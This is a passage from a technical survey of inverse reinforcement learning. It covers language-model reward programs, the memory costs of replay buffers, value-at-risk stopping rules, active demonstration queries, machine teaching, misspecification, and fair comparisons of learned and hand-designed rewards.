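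Readable code does not help when the goal is hard to express in code. For example, Sapora and colleagues note that rewarding a robot for going to a cat would require a program that recognises cats in images. They suggest letting the language model call existing image-recognition models for such steps.

### Does pre-training count as data?

If MPG's 2,000 related demonstrations count, the text and code that trained GRACE's language model arguably should too. Sapora and colleagues suggest that GRACE needs so few demonstrations because of the model's prior knowledge. BabyAI has been public since 2018, so GPT-4o may have been trained on its source code, including the rules that decide when an agent has succeeded.

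Two results suggest that the model did not simply recall those rules. Accuracy rose from about 0.6 with one demonstration to 1.00 with eight, whereas a model that had memorised the rules would have needed only enough demonstrations to identify the level. In another published example, the first program had the wrong code numbers for some colours, and the search corrected them using states that the program had got wrong.

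The three new levels, which Sapora and colleagues wrote to rule out recall, give some evidence the other way. On average, GRACE beat the true reward on the existing levels, but it fell well behind on one of the new ones. On the other two, even the true reward produced almost no success, so they can't be used to tell a good reward from a bad one, and the evidence comes from a single level. Newer language models would probably write better rewards than GPT-4o, but they may also have seen these levels since the paper came out.

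Someone with a new task can reasonably leave pre-training out of the count, because the language model already exists and they need only the demonstrations, the calls to the model and the practice. The same applies to MPG if a suitable library of recordings is already available, and to BASIS if someone has already trained it in the right environment.

A comparison between learning algorithms has to account for pre-training, because a method can appear to learn quickly when most of what it needed was already in the pre-trained model. GAIL's reward model in BabyAI was pre-trained too, but on different data and at a much smaller scale. A fairer experiment would give both methods the same grid and instruction, and replace the words in the instruction with meaningless labels. If GRACE still needed only eight demonstrations, its search would explain the low number. If it needed hundreds, the low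 number in the original experiment would be mostly due to what the language model had already learned about words like "ball" and "door".

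## What each method keeps in memory

A learner that needs few demonstrations may still have to store old policies, old rewards or a long record of its own practice. People sometimes call part of this a "reward buffer", which can mean the reward values attached to past transitions or a collection of past reward models. The two can differ greatly in size.

### Demonstrations, summaries and samples

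Abbeel and Ng's learner can delete the demonstrations as soon as it has averaged their features. In the driving experiment, that left 15 numbers to store per driving style. GAIL and methods based on it have to keep the demonstrations because the discriminator uses them throughout training. Reusing a distance reward also requires keeping them.

The method in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration* (Li and Burdick, 2017) keeps only the latest observation. It is intended for uses such as a robot that watches a person at home for months. The method uses the softmax model to predict the person's next action from its current reward estimate. Once the person acts, it adjusts the reward parameters to make that action more likely, then discards the observation. Over 150,000 simulated actions, the learned reward became more closely correlated with the true one.

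The paper describes the method's storage as limited but doesn't measure it. By calculation, the 10-by-10 gridworld needs 12 KB to store 100 reward weights for each of 30 random starting points, while storing all 150,000 state-action pairs would take 1.2 MB. The learner must also know the transition probabilities, which take 160 KB as a full table. The method uses less memory but more computation, because it recalculates the value of every state 30 times after each observation.

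Bayesian IRL stores samples from the posterior over rewards. Ten thousand samples of 64 weights take 2.6 MB, but a thousand samples of a neural network with 233,000 parameters take 0.93 GB. A running average of the sampled rewards is enough to choose a policy, because a policy's expected return under the posterior equals its return under the average reward. But the average doesn't show how uncertain the learner is about the reward.

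### Why old policies may be needed

The 2004 algorithm adds a policy to its list in every round, and its guarantee may apply only to a mixture of those policies. In the example of the coin-tossing driver, one policy on the list parks in the garage and another parks at the café. The café policy earns nothing if only the garage matters, while the expert earns 3.645. If only the café matters, the garage policy earns 0.81 and the expert earns 4.455. Either policy alone can therefore do much worse than the expert, but an even mixture of the two matches the expert in both cases.

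A mixture's return is the weighted average of its members' returns, so under any reward some member does at least as well as the mixture. Without the true reward, the algorithm can't identify that member. A person who watches the members and picks one, as in the driving experiment, can delete the rest.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) describes two standard ways to use this history. In one, the learner chooses a reward that separates the expert from an even mixture of all past policies, then trains a policy on that reward. In the other, it chooses a reward that separates the expert from only the latest policy, but trains the next policy on the average of all past rewards. Either kind of averaging stops a learner from switching endlessly between the garage and the café, and with the second kind, the two opposite rewards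 cancel out.

Averaging reward functions takes little memory when each is a weighted sum of features, because the learner stores only a running average of the weights. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks generally doesn't average their outputs, so the learner must keep both networks or train a new one to imitate their average output.

A replay buffer can replace the old policies. If it holds the same number of runs from each past policy, drawing from it at random is the same as sampling from the mixture. Swamy and colleagues use a buffer this way in one version of their algorithm, and their guarantee for that version covers the mixture of all its policies. For the version that uses only the latest policy, they prove that at least one of the policies is good, and they select the one with the lowest validation error.

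Most recent methods return a single policy. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) justifies this by the bonus for randomness. The bonus makes the best policy change smoothly with the reward, whereas without it a slight change in the reward can change the policy abruptly. A single policy can then be close to the solution of the game.

### When stored rewards go stale

In ordinary reinforcement learning, each entry in a replay buffer contains a state, an action, the next state and the reward. The reward function is fixed, so the stored reward stays correct. In IRL the reward function changes during training. Suppose GAIL's discriminator at first gives a transition a 0.9 probability of coming from the expert, for a reward of 2.30, and later gives it 0.5, for a reward of 0.69. If the learner still uses the old reward, then with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 it will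 estimate the value of repeating that transition forever as 23 instead of 6.9.

The simplest remedy is to leave the reward out of the buffer and compute it whenever the learner draws a transition. DAC does this, as does ReplayIRL, from *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baghi and Dudek, 2021). This requires one pass through the reward network per sampled transition. The learner's value estimates can still be out of date because it trained them on earlier rewards.

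*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) avoids the problem by never changing the reward. It gives every demonstrated transition a reward of 1 and every transition from the learner's own practice a reward of 0. The learner doesn't train a reward model, and it doesn't have to store the rewards if it keeps the two kinds of transition in separate buffers. The reward of 1 also raises the value of actions that lead back to demonstrated states, which gives the learner an incentive to return to them when it strays.

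A learner that imitates well fills its own buffer with expert-like transitions, all given a reward of 0. If 1,000 demonstrated transitions, each with a reward of 1, were mixed with a million nearly identical ones from practice, the average reward for acting like the expert would fall to about 0.001. SQIL therefore draws half of each training batch from the demonstrations, so the average is still ½ even if the learner's behaviour becomes identical to the expert's. Reddy and colleagues also recommend stopping once the training error reaches its minimum.

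They tested SQIL on a car-racing game in which the learner saw only images. In one condition, the car started at a right angle to the track, a situation missing from the demonstrations:

| Method | Car starts along the track | Car starts at a right angle |
|---|---|---|
| SQIL | 704 | 375 |
| Cloning | 698 | −45 |
| GAIL | −66 | −97 |
| Expert | 704 | 480 |

Cloning worked well enough until the starting position changed. GAIL failed in both conditions, probably because it had to train a discriminator on raw images. On the simulated robots Humanoid and HalfCheetah, SQIL did about as well as GAIL, but the comparison favours SQIL because its score was its best run of ten consecutive training episodes, while the scores for GAIL and cloning came from earlier published results.

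Reddy and colleagues did not prove that SQIL would match the expert, even with unlimited demonstrations. SQIL also doesn't produce a reward usable in other environments.

IQ-Learn and SFM take a third option and use no separate reward model. This avoids stale rewards, but both methods still have to store experience. LSIQ, a later version of IQ-Learn, needed such a large replay buffer and such large batches for the Unitree G1 humanoid that Diwan and colleagues had to run it on a bigger graphics card than the other methods.

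### A reward made of past runs

AdRIL, from *Of Moments and Matching*, is close to SQIL but updates its rewards. It calculates the reward for a state-action pair x directly from stored data:

r(x) = average similarity of x to the expert's pairs − average similarity of x to the learner's past pairs

In the simplest version, two pairs have a similarity of 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. If no state occurs twice, then after k rounds each expert pair has a reward of 1, each pair from the learner's past runs has a negative reward proportional to 1/k, and every other pair has a reward of 0.

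Suppose the demonstrations contain 1,000 pairs and the learner adds 1,000 of its own in every round. After the first round, each of the learner's pairs gets a reward of −1. After the tenth, the learner has 10,000 pairs, and each gets −0.1. The total penalty stays at 1,000, which balances the total reward for the expert's pairs. The learner doesn't need to store the reward for its own pairs, which changes every round, because it can compute that reward from the round number alone.

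AdRIL's replay buffer serves as its reward model, so dropping the oldest transitions to save space, as an ordinary replay buffer can, would change the reward. A more flexible measure of similarity would also make the reward require much more computation. With a million stored pairs, a batch of 256 would require 256 million comparisons.

Swamy and colleagues describe SQIL as a degenerate case of AdRIL that never updates its discriminator and therefore loses the guarantee. In their simulated robot tasks, AdRIL beat GAIL in every environment and avoided SQIL's sudden collapse in performance.

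### How trust-region IRL stores its reward

TRIRL's reward is a running sum of discriminator outputs, so its exact value depends on every discriminator since training began. Diwan and colleagues thought keeping them all would take too many resources. Training a single network in every round to approximate the sum would save space, but the network's errors could make training unstable.

As a compromise, TRIRL keeps the k most recent discriminators and one fitted network that stands in for all the older ones. To compute a transition's reward, it starts with the fitted network's output and applies the k updates in order. Each update shrinks the fitted network's weight in the result. With a corrected step size of 0.125, that weight is 88% when k = 1, 3.5% when k = 25 and about two millionths when k = 100, so the network's errors hardly matter when k is large. The best values of k were between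 80 and 120, though TRIRL often beat the older methods even with a small k.

Diwan and colleagues measured the memory this takes on the graphics card. The other papers introduced here give no memory measurements. On Ant, they found:

| Discriminators kept (k) | Memory (GB) | Seconds per million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 71 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 71 |
| 25 | 2.53 | 76 |
| 50 | 2.53 | 78 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 82 |

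The stored networks can account for only a small part of the increase. Each discriminator has three layers of 256 units. Even with Humanoid's inputs, which are larger than Ant's, it has about 233,000 parameters, which take up 0.93 MB as 32-bit numbers. The buffer also holds a fitted reward network from each recent round, because each one in turn becomes the starting point. By calculation, a hundred of each take about 190 MB, but the measured memory rose by 1,610 MB between k = 1 and k = 25 and then stopped rising. Temporary results from running many discriminators at once and the way the software reserves memory may each account for some of the difference, but the measurements don't separate the two.

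Across all tasks, TRIRL used 7.58 GB and GAIL 1.12 GB. The paper calls the buffer's effect on memory minimal, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly sevenfold difference. Some of the figures for other methods also look misplaced. For example, AMP is listed at 1.01 GB in the all-task table and 3.69 GB in the Ant table, while LSIQ is listed at 3.69 GB and 2.54 GB. GAIL and AIRL have identical figures in both tables, so the Ant table is a poor basis for comparing TRIRL with other methods.

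### A million Humanoid transitions

A calculation for Humanoid shows what takes up the space. Each observation has 376 numbers and each action has 17. At four bytes per number, one transition takes

(376 + 17 + 376) × 4 = 3,076 bytes

because the buffer holds the observations before and after the action. A million transitions take about 3.1 GB. Their reward values take 4 MB, or 0.13% as much. Since the observation after one action is also the one before the next, a more careful program could store each only once. That would save about 1.5 GB, which is far more than the learner could save by dropping the rewards.

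The other items are small by comparison. These sizes are also calculations, using networks like TRIRL's:

| Item | Size |
|---|---|
| One demonstration of 1,000 steps | 1.6 MB |
| 30 such demonstrations | 47 MB |
| One reward value for each of a million transitions | 4 MB |
| One reward network | 0.93 MB |
| 30 past policies | 28 MB |
| 100 past reward networks | 93 MB |
| 41,000 transitions | 126 MB |
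| A million transitions | 3,076 MB |

Diwan and colleagues' learners processed roughly 41,000 transitions at once. GAIL in its usual form needs to keep only its latest batch, so DAC uses more memory in exchange for needing a tenth as much practice. With a million transitions in its buffer, DAC would store about 24 times as many as a batch of 41,000.

Reward values take up a noticeable share of the buffer only when states are very small. On the street, the state, action, next state and reward are one number each, so the reward takes a quarter of the space, but the whole buffer for a million transitions is only 16 MB. Storing values also wastes memory if the learner uses many past reward models. For a hundred reward models and a million transitions, the values would take 400 MB. The networks that produce them would take less than a quarter of that and can also score new transitions.

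A reward model with seven billion parameters takes 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, so ten past versions would take 140 GB. Recomputing rewards with a model this large would also be slow, so it could make sense to store the reward values until the model changes. The programs in GRACE's population take very little memory, since each is a short piece of text.

### The same calculation for images

With images, the rewards take up an even smaller share of memory. Atari learners commonly use greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, with one byte per pixel, and take the last four frames as one observation. Each observation therefore takes 28,224 bytes. If the buffer holds the observations before and after every action, a million transitions take 56 GB. The reward values take 4 MB, or 0.007% of that amount.

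Most of the 56 GB is duplicate data, because each frame is stored up to eight times. Storing each frame once and assembling the observations when needed reduces the total to about 7 GB. Converting the pixels to 32-bit numbers before storing them would raise the 56 GB to 226 GB. The way a program stores images is therefore the first thing to check when memory is short.

### What reusing experience gains

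Baghi and Dudek's ReplayIRL learned to walk through crowds from recordings of pedestrians, which contained their positions but not their actions. In the simulation, the learner replaced one pedestrian at a time and had to reach that person's destination while the others followed their recorded paths. Training used recordings of 365 pedestrians, so the experiment did not test learning from few demonstrations.

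ReplayIRL trains its policy on old transitions from its buffer, as DAC does, and also updates its reward by comparing the pedestrians' paths with old runs from it. An earlier method, det-MEDIRL, had to run its policy in the simulator many times before every reward update. ReplayIRL's average features stopped getting closer to the pedestrians' after about 100,000 simulator steps, while det-MEDIRL's had only begun to settle after ten million.

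Training time fell by less, from 28.4 hours to 7.2, because reusing a transition still takes computation. The hundredfold saving is somewhat uncertain because Baghi and Dudek measured how closely ReplayIRL matched the pedestrians using runs from its buffer, which included behaviour from older policies. But in separate tests on two other sets of pedestrians, the trained policy reached its goal without a collision more often than det-MEDIRL's policy did, so the faster training didn't produce a worse policy.

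The replay buffer can also hold the demonstrations. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) does this with maximum-entropy IRL, drawing half of every batch from the expert. Unlike SQIL, its learner scores these transitions with the current learned reward, so it can learn which states earn a high reward without first reaching them. The extra memory is negligible because an IRL learner already has the demonstrations.

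Their second change uses the expert's next action. To estimate the value of a state, the learner normally asks what its own policy would do there, and early in training the policy may choose badly. For the expert's states, Wu and Choudhury combine both actions:

V = α log( exp(Q_expert/α) + exp(Q_policy/α) )

where α sets the strength of the bonus for randomness. If the policy's action is worth 5, the expert's is worth 8 and α = 1, the estimate is 8.05. The learner therefore recognises a good state before its policy knows how to use it.

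The table shows how many rounds of training the learner needed to reach 70% of the expert's return, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Original method | Expert transitions in the buffer | Both changes | Speed-up from the buffer alone | Speed-up from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 126 | 83 | 7 | 1.5 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah | 245 | 234 | 115 | 1.05 | 2.1 |
| Walker2d | 296 | 160 | 88 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
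| Ant | 242 | 129 | 93 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

The speed-ups of 2.13 to 18 times in the paper's abstract come from both changes together. Putting expert transitions in the buffer nearly halved the training on Walker2d and Ant but hardly helped on HalfCheetah, and most of the gain on Hopper came from the second change. Each round takes 5,000 steps of policy training plus 10,000 for the reward update. All of these gains are in the amount of practice the learner needs, so they don't show that it could manage with fewer demonstrations.

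The learner still needs its own experience. When Wu and Choudhury varied the share of expert data in each batch, 25%, 50% and 75% worked about equally well, but 100% did worse. They suggest that a learner trained only on high-reward transitions has no data to lower its value estimates for states the expert never visited, so it overvalues them.

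## How a learner can tell that it has enough demonstrations

Most of the experiments so far measured success with the true reward, which the learner never saw. Someone teaching a real task doesn't have that reward. Without it, the learner can't calculate its regret (the return it loses by following its own policy instead of the best one), so it can't tell whether another demonstration would help.

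Worst-case bounds such as Abbeel and Ng's avoid this problem but can require over a million demonstrations. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) presents a method that lets the learner determine when it has enough demonstrations.

### Bounding a loss that nobody can measure

The method uses Bayesian IRL to infer which rewards are plausible, then calculates how much the learned policy would lose under each. Suppose the café on the street is worth either 0 or 2 per step, with equal probability, and the learner plans to park in the garage. From cell 3, this plan loses nothing if the café is worth 0. If the café is worth 2, the plan loses 9, because it earns 11 while parking at the café would earn 20.

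Under the softmax model with β = 1, a driver in cell 3 goes right 63% of the time if the café is worthless and 26% of the time if it is worth 2. Seeing the driver go right once raises the probability that the café is worthless from 50% to 71%. Three such moves raise it to 94%. Four raise it to 97%, so the learner can then be at least 95% sure that its plan loses nothing.

Trinh and colleagues express this with value-at-risk, a measure from finance. The 95% value-at-risk is the level that the loss stays at or below with 95% probability. In the example it is 9 until the fourth move and 0 afterwards.

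A loss of 9 means little without knowing the scale of the reward, so they normalise the regret:

normalised regret = (best return − learner's return) / (best return − random policy's return)

If the best policy earns 10, a random one 2 and the learner 8, the normalised regret is 0.25. The teacher chooses an acceptable level, such as 0.3, and the learner repeats these steps:

1. Collect a demonstration and draw a set of reward functions from the updated posterior.
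2. Find the best policy for the most probable reward.
3. Calculate that policy's normalised regret under every sampled reward.
4. Use these regrets to calculate an upper bound on the 95% value-at-risk.
5. Stop if the bound is no higher than the chosen level. Otherwise, ask for another demonstration.

### Allowing for sampling error

With 100 sampled rewards, the obvious estimate of the 95% value-at-risk is the 95th-smallest regret, but this could be too low by chance. Trinh and colleagues adapted a correction from Brown and Niekum's *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

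Each sampled regret has a 5% chance of exceeding the true value-at-risk. The chance that none of the 100 exceeds it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, and the chance that exactly one does is 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹, or 3.1%. At least two therefore exceed it 96.3% of the time, and the second-largest regret is then a valid upper bound. The third-largest would be valid only 88% of the time. With fewer than 59 samples, even the largest regret is a valid bound less than 95% of the time.

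This calculation assumes independent samples. Bayesian IRL usually draws its samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which each sample resembles the one before, so 100 of them contain less information than 100 independent samples would.

Brown and Niekum tested the bound, without normalising the regret, on 200 random 9-by-9 gridworlds. The 95% value-at-risk bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration of 100 steps and 0.13 after nine. It was at least as high as the true loss 98% of the time. Syed and Schapire's worst-case bound was 143 after one demonstration and 48 after nine, although no policy in these gridworlds can lose more than 20. Reducing that bound to 0.94 would take 23,146 demonstrations.

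Syed and Schapire's bound holds regardless of how the expert chooses actions, while the value-at-risk bound relies on the prior and the softmax model of those choices.

The value-at-risk bound can also rank policies from other sources. Brown and Niekum tested this with one demonstration of safe driving that used all three lanes of a highway. The bound correctly ranked three policies from best to worst: one that drove safely but preferred the right lane, one that ignored other cars, and one that tried to hit them. A worst-case bound based on feature totals ranked the safe policy last because its choice of lanes differed most from the demonstration.

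### Stopping in four simulated tasks

Trinh and colleagues first tested their bound in a 5-by-5 gridworld with four features. Each demonstration was a single state-action pair, meaning a cell and the best move from it. The bound came close to zero within five or six demonstrations, when the learner had seen the best move for at most a quarter of the cells.

They then tested the stopping rule on gridworlds, a driving task, a moon-landing game and a task where a robot must reach a goal smoothly while avoiding lava. In the last two, which have continuous states, each demonstration was a whole trajectory. A simulated expert gave optimal demonstrations from random states.

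They compared the rule with two simpler ones:

- The convergence rule stops when the learned policy has stayed the same for a set number of demonstrations.
- The validation rule sets aside every few demonstrations and stops when the policy chooses the expert's action in all of them.

The researchers measured stopping accuracy with the F1 score, which falls when a learner stops too early or continues after its regret is low enough. A learner that stops correctly 90 times, stops too early 10 times and never continues too long scores 90/95, or about 0.95.

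In the gridworld and driving tasks, the value-at-risk rule scored close to 1 for every permitted regret from 0.1 to 0.5. It needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the validation rule. The convergence rule needed fewer still, by a median of 12%, but it was much less accurate. In the two continuous tasks, the value-at-risk rule needed the fewest demonstrations. It was significantly more accurate than the convergence rule, but not significantly more accurate than the validation rule.

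The convergence rule fails because a policy can stop changing when the demonstrations are repetitive. On the street, recordings of the driver leaving cell 1 would never change a plan to park in the garage, and the learner would learn little about the café from them. The validation rule wastes demonstrations because the learner can't train on the ones it sets aside. It also rejects a policy that chooses a different but equally good action.

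The value-at-risk rule often needs more data than it did in the first gridworld. Trinh and colleagues also tried a version that stops once the learner is confident of improving on an existing policy by a chosen percentage. This version needed demonstrations in 67% of the states in the gridworld and driving tasks, and about six trajectories in the continuous tasks. They report similar numbers for the original rule.

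### Eleven human teachers

The value-at-risk rule, which allowed a normalised regret of 0.3, needed far fewer demonstrations from people. Trinh and colleagues asked 11 participants to teach the gridworld and driving tasks one state-action pair at a time, without telling them which stopping rule was in use. Afterwards, the participants rated from 1 to 5 how well the learned policy matched their intentions.

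| | Value-at-risk | Convergence | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld: share of states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Gridworld: rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. With human participants, the value-at-risk rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than in the simulations, even though 14% of the participants' gridworld demonstrations and 8% of their driving demonstrations were suboptimal. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the participants chose more informative states than the random ones used in the simulations.

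### Asking for a particular demonstration

The learner can also choose the states from which it requests demonstrations. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) introduced ActiveVaR, a method in which the learner requests a demonstration from the state where the value-at-risk is highest. In one gridworld, random queries needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to reach a very low worst-case loss. The gain was much smaller when Trinh and colleagues added this kind of query to their stopping rule, which reduced the share of states needed by about 13%.

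ActiveVaR can query the wrong state, because the regret from a state includes mistakes made later. Suppose a car reaches a junction where one turn earns 2 and the other loses 2, then a second junction where one turn earns 10 and the other loses 10. The learner has no information about which turn is better at either junction. Regret is highest from the first junction because it includes possible mistakes at the second, so ActiveVaR queries the first. With γ = 0.9 and runs equally likely to start at either junction, the answer reduces the expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5. Querying the second junction would have reduced it to 1.

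This example comes from Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, PAC-EIG, aims for a policy that is "probably approximately correct", meaning that its regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. To separate one decision from the next, it uses immediate regret, the loss from taking the learner's action once and acting optimally afterwards:

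max{ 0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, learner's action) }

For every state s and alternative action a, PAC-EIG classifies this number as zero, below ε(1 − γ), or higher. If the learner loses less than ε(1 − γ) at every step, its discounted total loss is below ε.

The learner doesn't know the true categories, which depend on the reward. Its acquisition function, the score it gives each possible query, is the amount of information it expects to gain about them. For a demonstration τ starting in state s₀, the score is

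I(τ; E) = average of [ log p(τ | E) − log p(τ) ]

where E is the full set of categories. A demonstration scores highly if the expert would behave differently depending on whether the learner's choices are good or bad.

In the example where the café is worth 0 or 2, finding out which is true takes one bit of information. Watching the driver make one move from cell 3 provides 0.12 bits on average. A move from cell 2 provides only 0.05, because going right is the best move there in either case.

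### Getting stuck on one state

Under an earlier rule, which Kweon and colleagues proposed in 2023, the learner looks for demonstrations in which the expert's actions are hardest to predict. But an action can be unpredictable simply because the choice doesn't matter. Bajgar and colleagues built a gridworld with a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave. Every action there has the same value, so a softmax expert chooses at random. With the earlier rule, the learner always asked for a demonstration from the jail and learned nothing useful. PAC-EIG gives the jail a score of zero because nothing the expert does there could reveal a mistake. With PAC-EIG, the learner found an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 versions of the gridworld.

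Bajgar and colleagues also proved that PAC-EIG can't get stuck this way:

1. If no policy meets the target yet, there is some state where the learner's action has at least a δ/S chance of being seriously wrong, where S is the number of states.
2. The learner always picks the action most likely to be optimal, so with A actions, that action also has at least a 1/A chance of being right.
3. The expert would behave differently in these two cases, so a demonstration from that state provides at least some minimum amount of information.
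4. The learner starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it must eventually meet the target.

Dividing the initial uncertainty by the minimum gain limits the expected number of queries to

4 log 3 · A³ (A − 1)⁴ S² / ( δ (1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² )

In a 10-by-10 gridworld with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the theorem's bound is about nine trillion queries. In the experiments, 50 queries were often enough to meet the same target with a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the learner visits frequently. The theorem is useful for ruling out endless uninformative queries, but it doesn't predict how many demonstrations a learner will need.

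That weighted version did best in the 10-by-10 gridworlds, where runs could start in only two places, and plain PAC-EIG did about as well as ActiveVaR. In 8-by-8 gridworlds where runs could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched Bajgar and colleagues' methods, so its flaw may not matter much in practice.

### Choosing the environment

Some rewards produce the same behaviour everywhere in an environment, so a learner cannot tell them apart by choosing the starting state. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment instead. A robotics lab, for example, can easily change an object's weight or friction, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

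Their learner first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests demonstrations in the environment that would most improve the least certain parts of that estimate. After n rounds, the largest loss across the available environments is at most proportional to 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, and this rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. In experiments, the method learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

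### A teacher who knows the reward

A teacher who knows the reward can do better than a learner that has to guess what to ask. Brown and Niekum (2018) looked for the smallest set of demonstrations that teaches a task in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

The starting point is the set of all rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal, such as the café rewards between −9 and 1 in the original street example. Each demonstrated action limits what the reward can be. Going right from cell 3 shows that the café is worth at most 1, and going right from cell 2 shows that it is worth at least −9. One run from cell 2 to the garage includes both actions, so the learner gets all the information about the reward that the policy can provide. Runs from cell 3 would leave the lower limit unknown, however many there were.

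Brown and Niekum's algorithm, SCOT, lists the limits that matter, then repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most remaining ones. This greedy approach doesn't always find the smallest set of demonstrations. Brown and Niekum give its guarantee as a factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. For such methods, this usually means that the chosen set covers at least 63% as much as the best set of the same size.

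In 9-by-9 gridworlds with eight features, SCOT selected 17 state-action pairs on average. A learner trained on only those pairs chose a wrong action in 0.7% of states. An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes, designed to shrink the volume of possible rewards, stopped after about eight pairs even at its most thorough setting, and its learner chose a wrong action in 19% of states.

SCOT needs the true reward, so a learner can't use it to decide when to stop, but it provides a benchmark for the learner's queries. In 100 random 10-by-10 gridworlds, queries based on value-at-risk came close to SCOT's sequence of demonstrations, while queries based on unpredictable actions eventually did no better than random ones.

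A learner can also need fewer demonstrations if it assumes that they were chosen to teach it. Brown and Niekum's BIO-IRL gives more weight to rewards that a good teacher would have used those demonstrations to teach. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned from fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL did. However, the SCOT algorithm chose those demonstrations, and a person who chooses carelessly could mislead the learner.

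### When the model of the expert or the features are wrong

A learner that overestimates the expert's reliability will stop too soon. Suppose the driver's true β is 1, but the learner assumes 5. After seeing one move to the right from cell 3, the learner is 99% sure that the café is worthless, so it stops. But if the café is worth 2, the driver goes right 26% of the time, so the learner would choose the wrong policy in about a quarter of such cases.

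Brown and Niekum found the same problem in their 2017 experiments with an expert who acted at random a fifth of the time. The learner's bounds were often below the true loss when it assumed a reliability of 50, but were accurate when it assumed a value above 1 and up to 10. In a small test by Trinh and colleagues, the rate of premature stops stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

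*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, with unlimited data, if β is the only mistake in the softmax model, the learned reward still ranks all policies correctly. A wrong β matters more for a stopping rule, which must use limited data, because β determines how quickly the learner becomes confident.

Other mistakes can persist however much data there is. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a learner that assumes a perfectly optimal expert tolerates no error in that assumption, while one that assumes a softmax model tolerates many kinds. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that even a very mild error in the model of the expert can lead to very large errors in the reward. Villin and colleagues find that a wrong model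 adds a loss only in proportion to how suboptimal the expert is, but they measure lost return, while Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions.

A missing feature can be harder to notice. Trinh and colleagues assume that the learner and the teacher use the same features. If the designer leaves out the café, the learner only has to decide whether the driver likes the garage. Moves from cells 1 and 2 towards the café look exactly like moves towards the garage, so the learner soon becomes certain that the driver likes the garage. Its value-at-risk falls to zero, even if the café is worth 2 and the learner's policy loses 9 from cell 3.

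Held-out demonstrations can reveal this mistake. If the driver repeatedly stays in cell 3, the recordings contradict the learned policy, however confident the learner is. Trinh and colleagues treated validation as an alternative to their rule, but a cautious teacher could require the learner to pass both tests.

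## Learned rewards compared with hand-designed rewards on robots and language models

A teacher could write the reward by hand instead of collecting demonstrations until a stopping rule is satisfied. Experiments can test whether a few demonstrations can replace that work, but they are easy to design so that one side wins.

### What makes a comparison fair

Suppose the driver on the street is hungry, and values each step at the café at 2 and each step in the garage at 1. A designer who doesn't know about the café writes a reward of 1 for the garage and 0 elsewhere. A learner infers the correct values from recordings. From cell 1, the two resulting policies earn:

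| Policy | Return under the designer's reward | Return under the driver's own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Park in the garage (trained on the designer's reward) | 7.29 | 8.91 |
| Park at the café (trained on the learned reward) | 0 | 16.2 |

The garage policy would beat or tie with any rival under the designer's reward, because the best policy for a reward is by definition the one with the highest return under it. A rival can score higher only if the learner fails to find that best policy, as when training on GRACE's rewards led to higher scores than training on BabyAI's own sparse rewards. Scoring policies by how closely they resemble the demonstrations is biased toward learned rewards instead. A fairer measure is one that neither reward includes, such as energy use, the time taken to finish or, in a classroom, how much the students learn.

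Both policies should also come from the same learning algorithm and the same amount of training. Otherwise, a better algorithm or more training could make one reward look better than it is.

Tuning effort is harder to equalise. Designers often try several rewards before settling on one, and a paper may describe only the last. IRL methods have many settings, and researchers often choose them using the true reward, as Orsini and colleagues did. A fair experiment would give both approaches the same number of working hours and trial runs, and count the time spent recording demonstrations. None of the experiments below meets all of these conditions.

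### Ten flights of a model helicopter

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) tried the 2004 feature-matching algorithm on a real radio-controlled helicopter. Their reward had 24 features, including the squared error in position and the squared change in the controls from one step to the next. They recorded an expert pilot and ran the algorithm on the recordings to find the weight of each feature.

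The algorithm's intermediate reward weights often led to policies that were unsafe to fly. Its guarantee covers only the final mixture of policies, and a bad policy before that point could destroy the helicopter.

Abbeel and colleagues therefore changed the weights by hand, concentrating on the features where the helicopter's flight differed most from the pilot's. For the flip, they spent about an hour finding weights that worked in simulation. The real helicopter then oscillated, which it hadn't done when the pilot flew it, so they increased the penalty for changing the controls.

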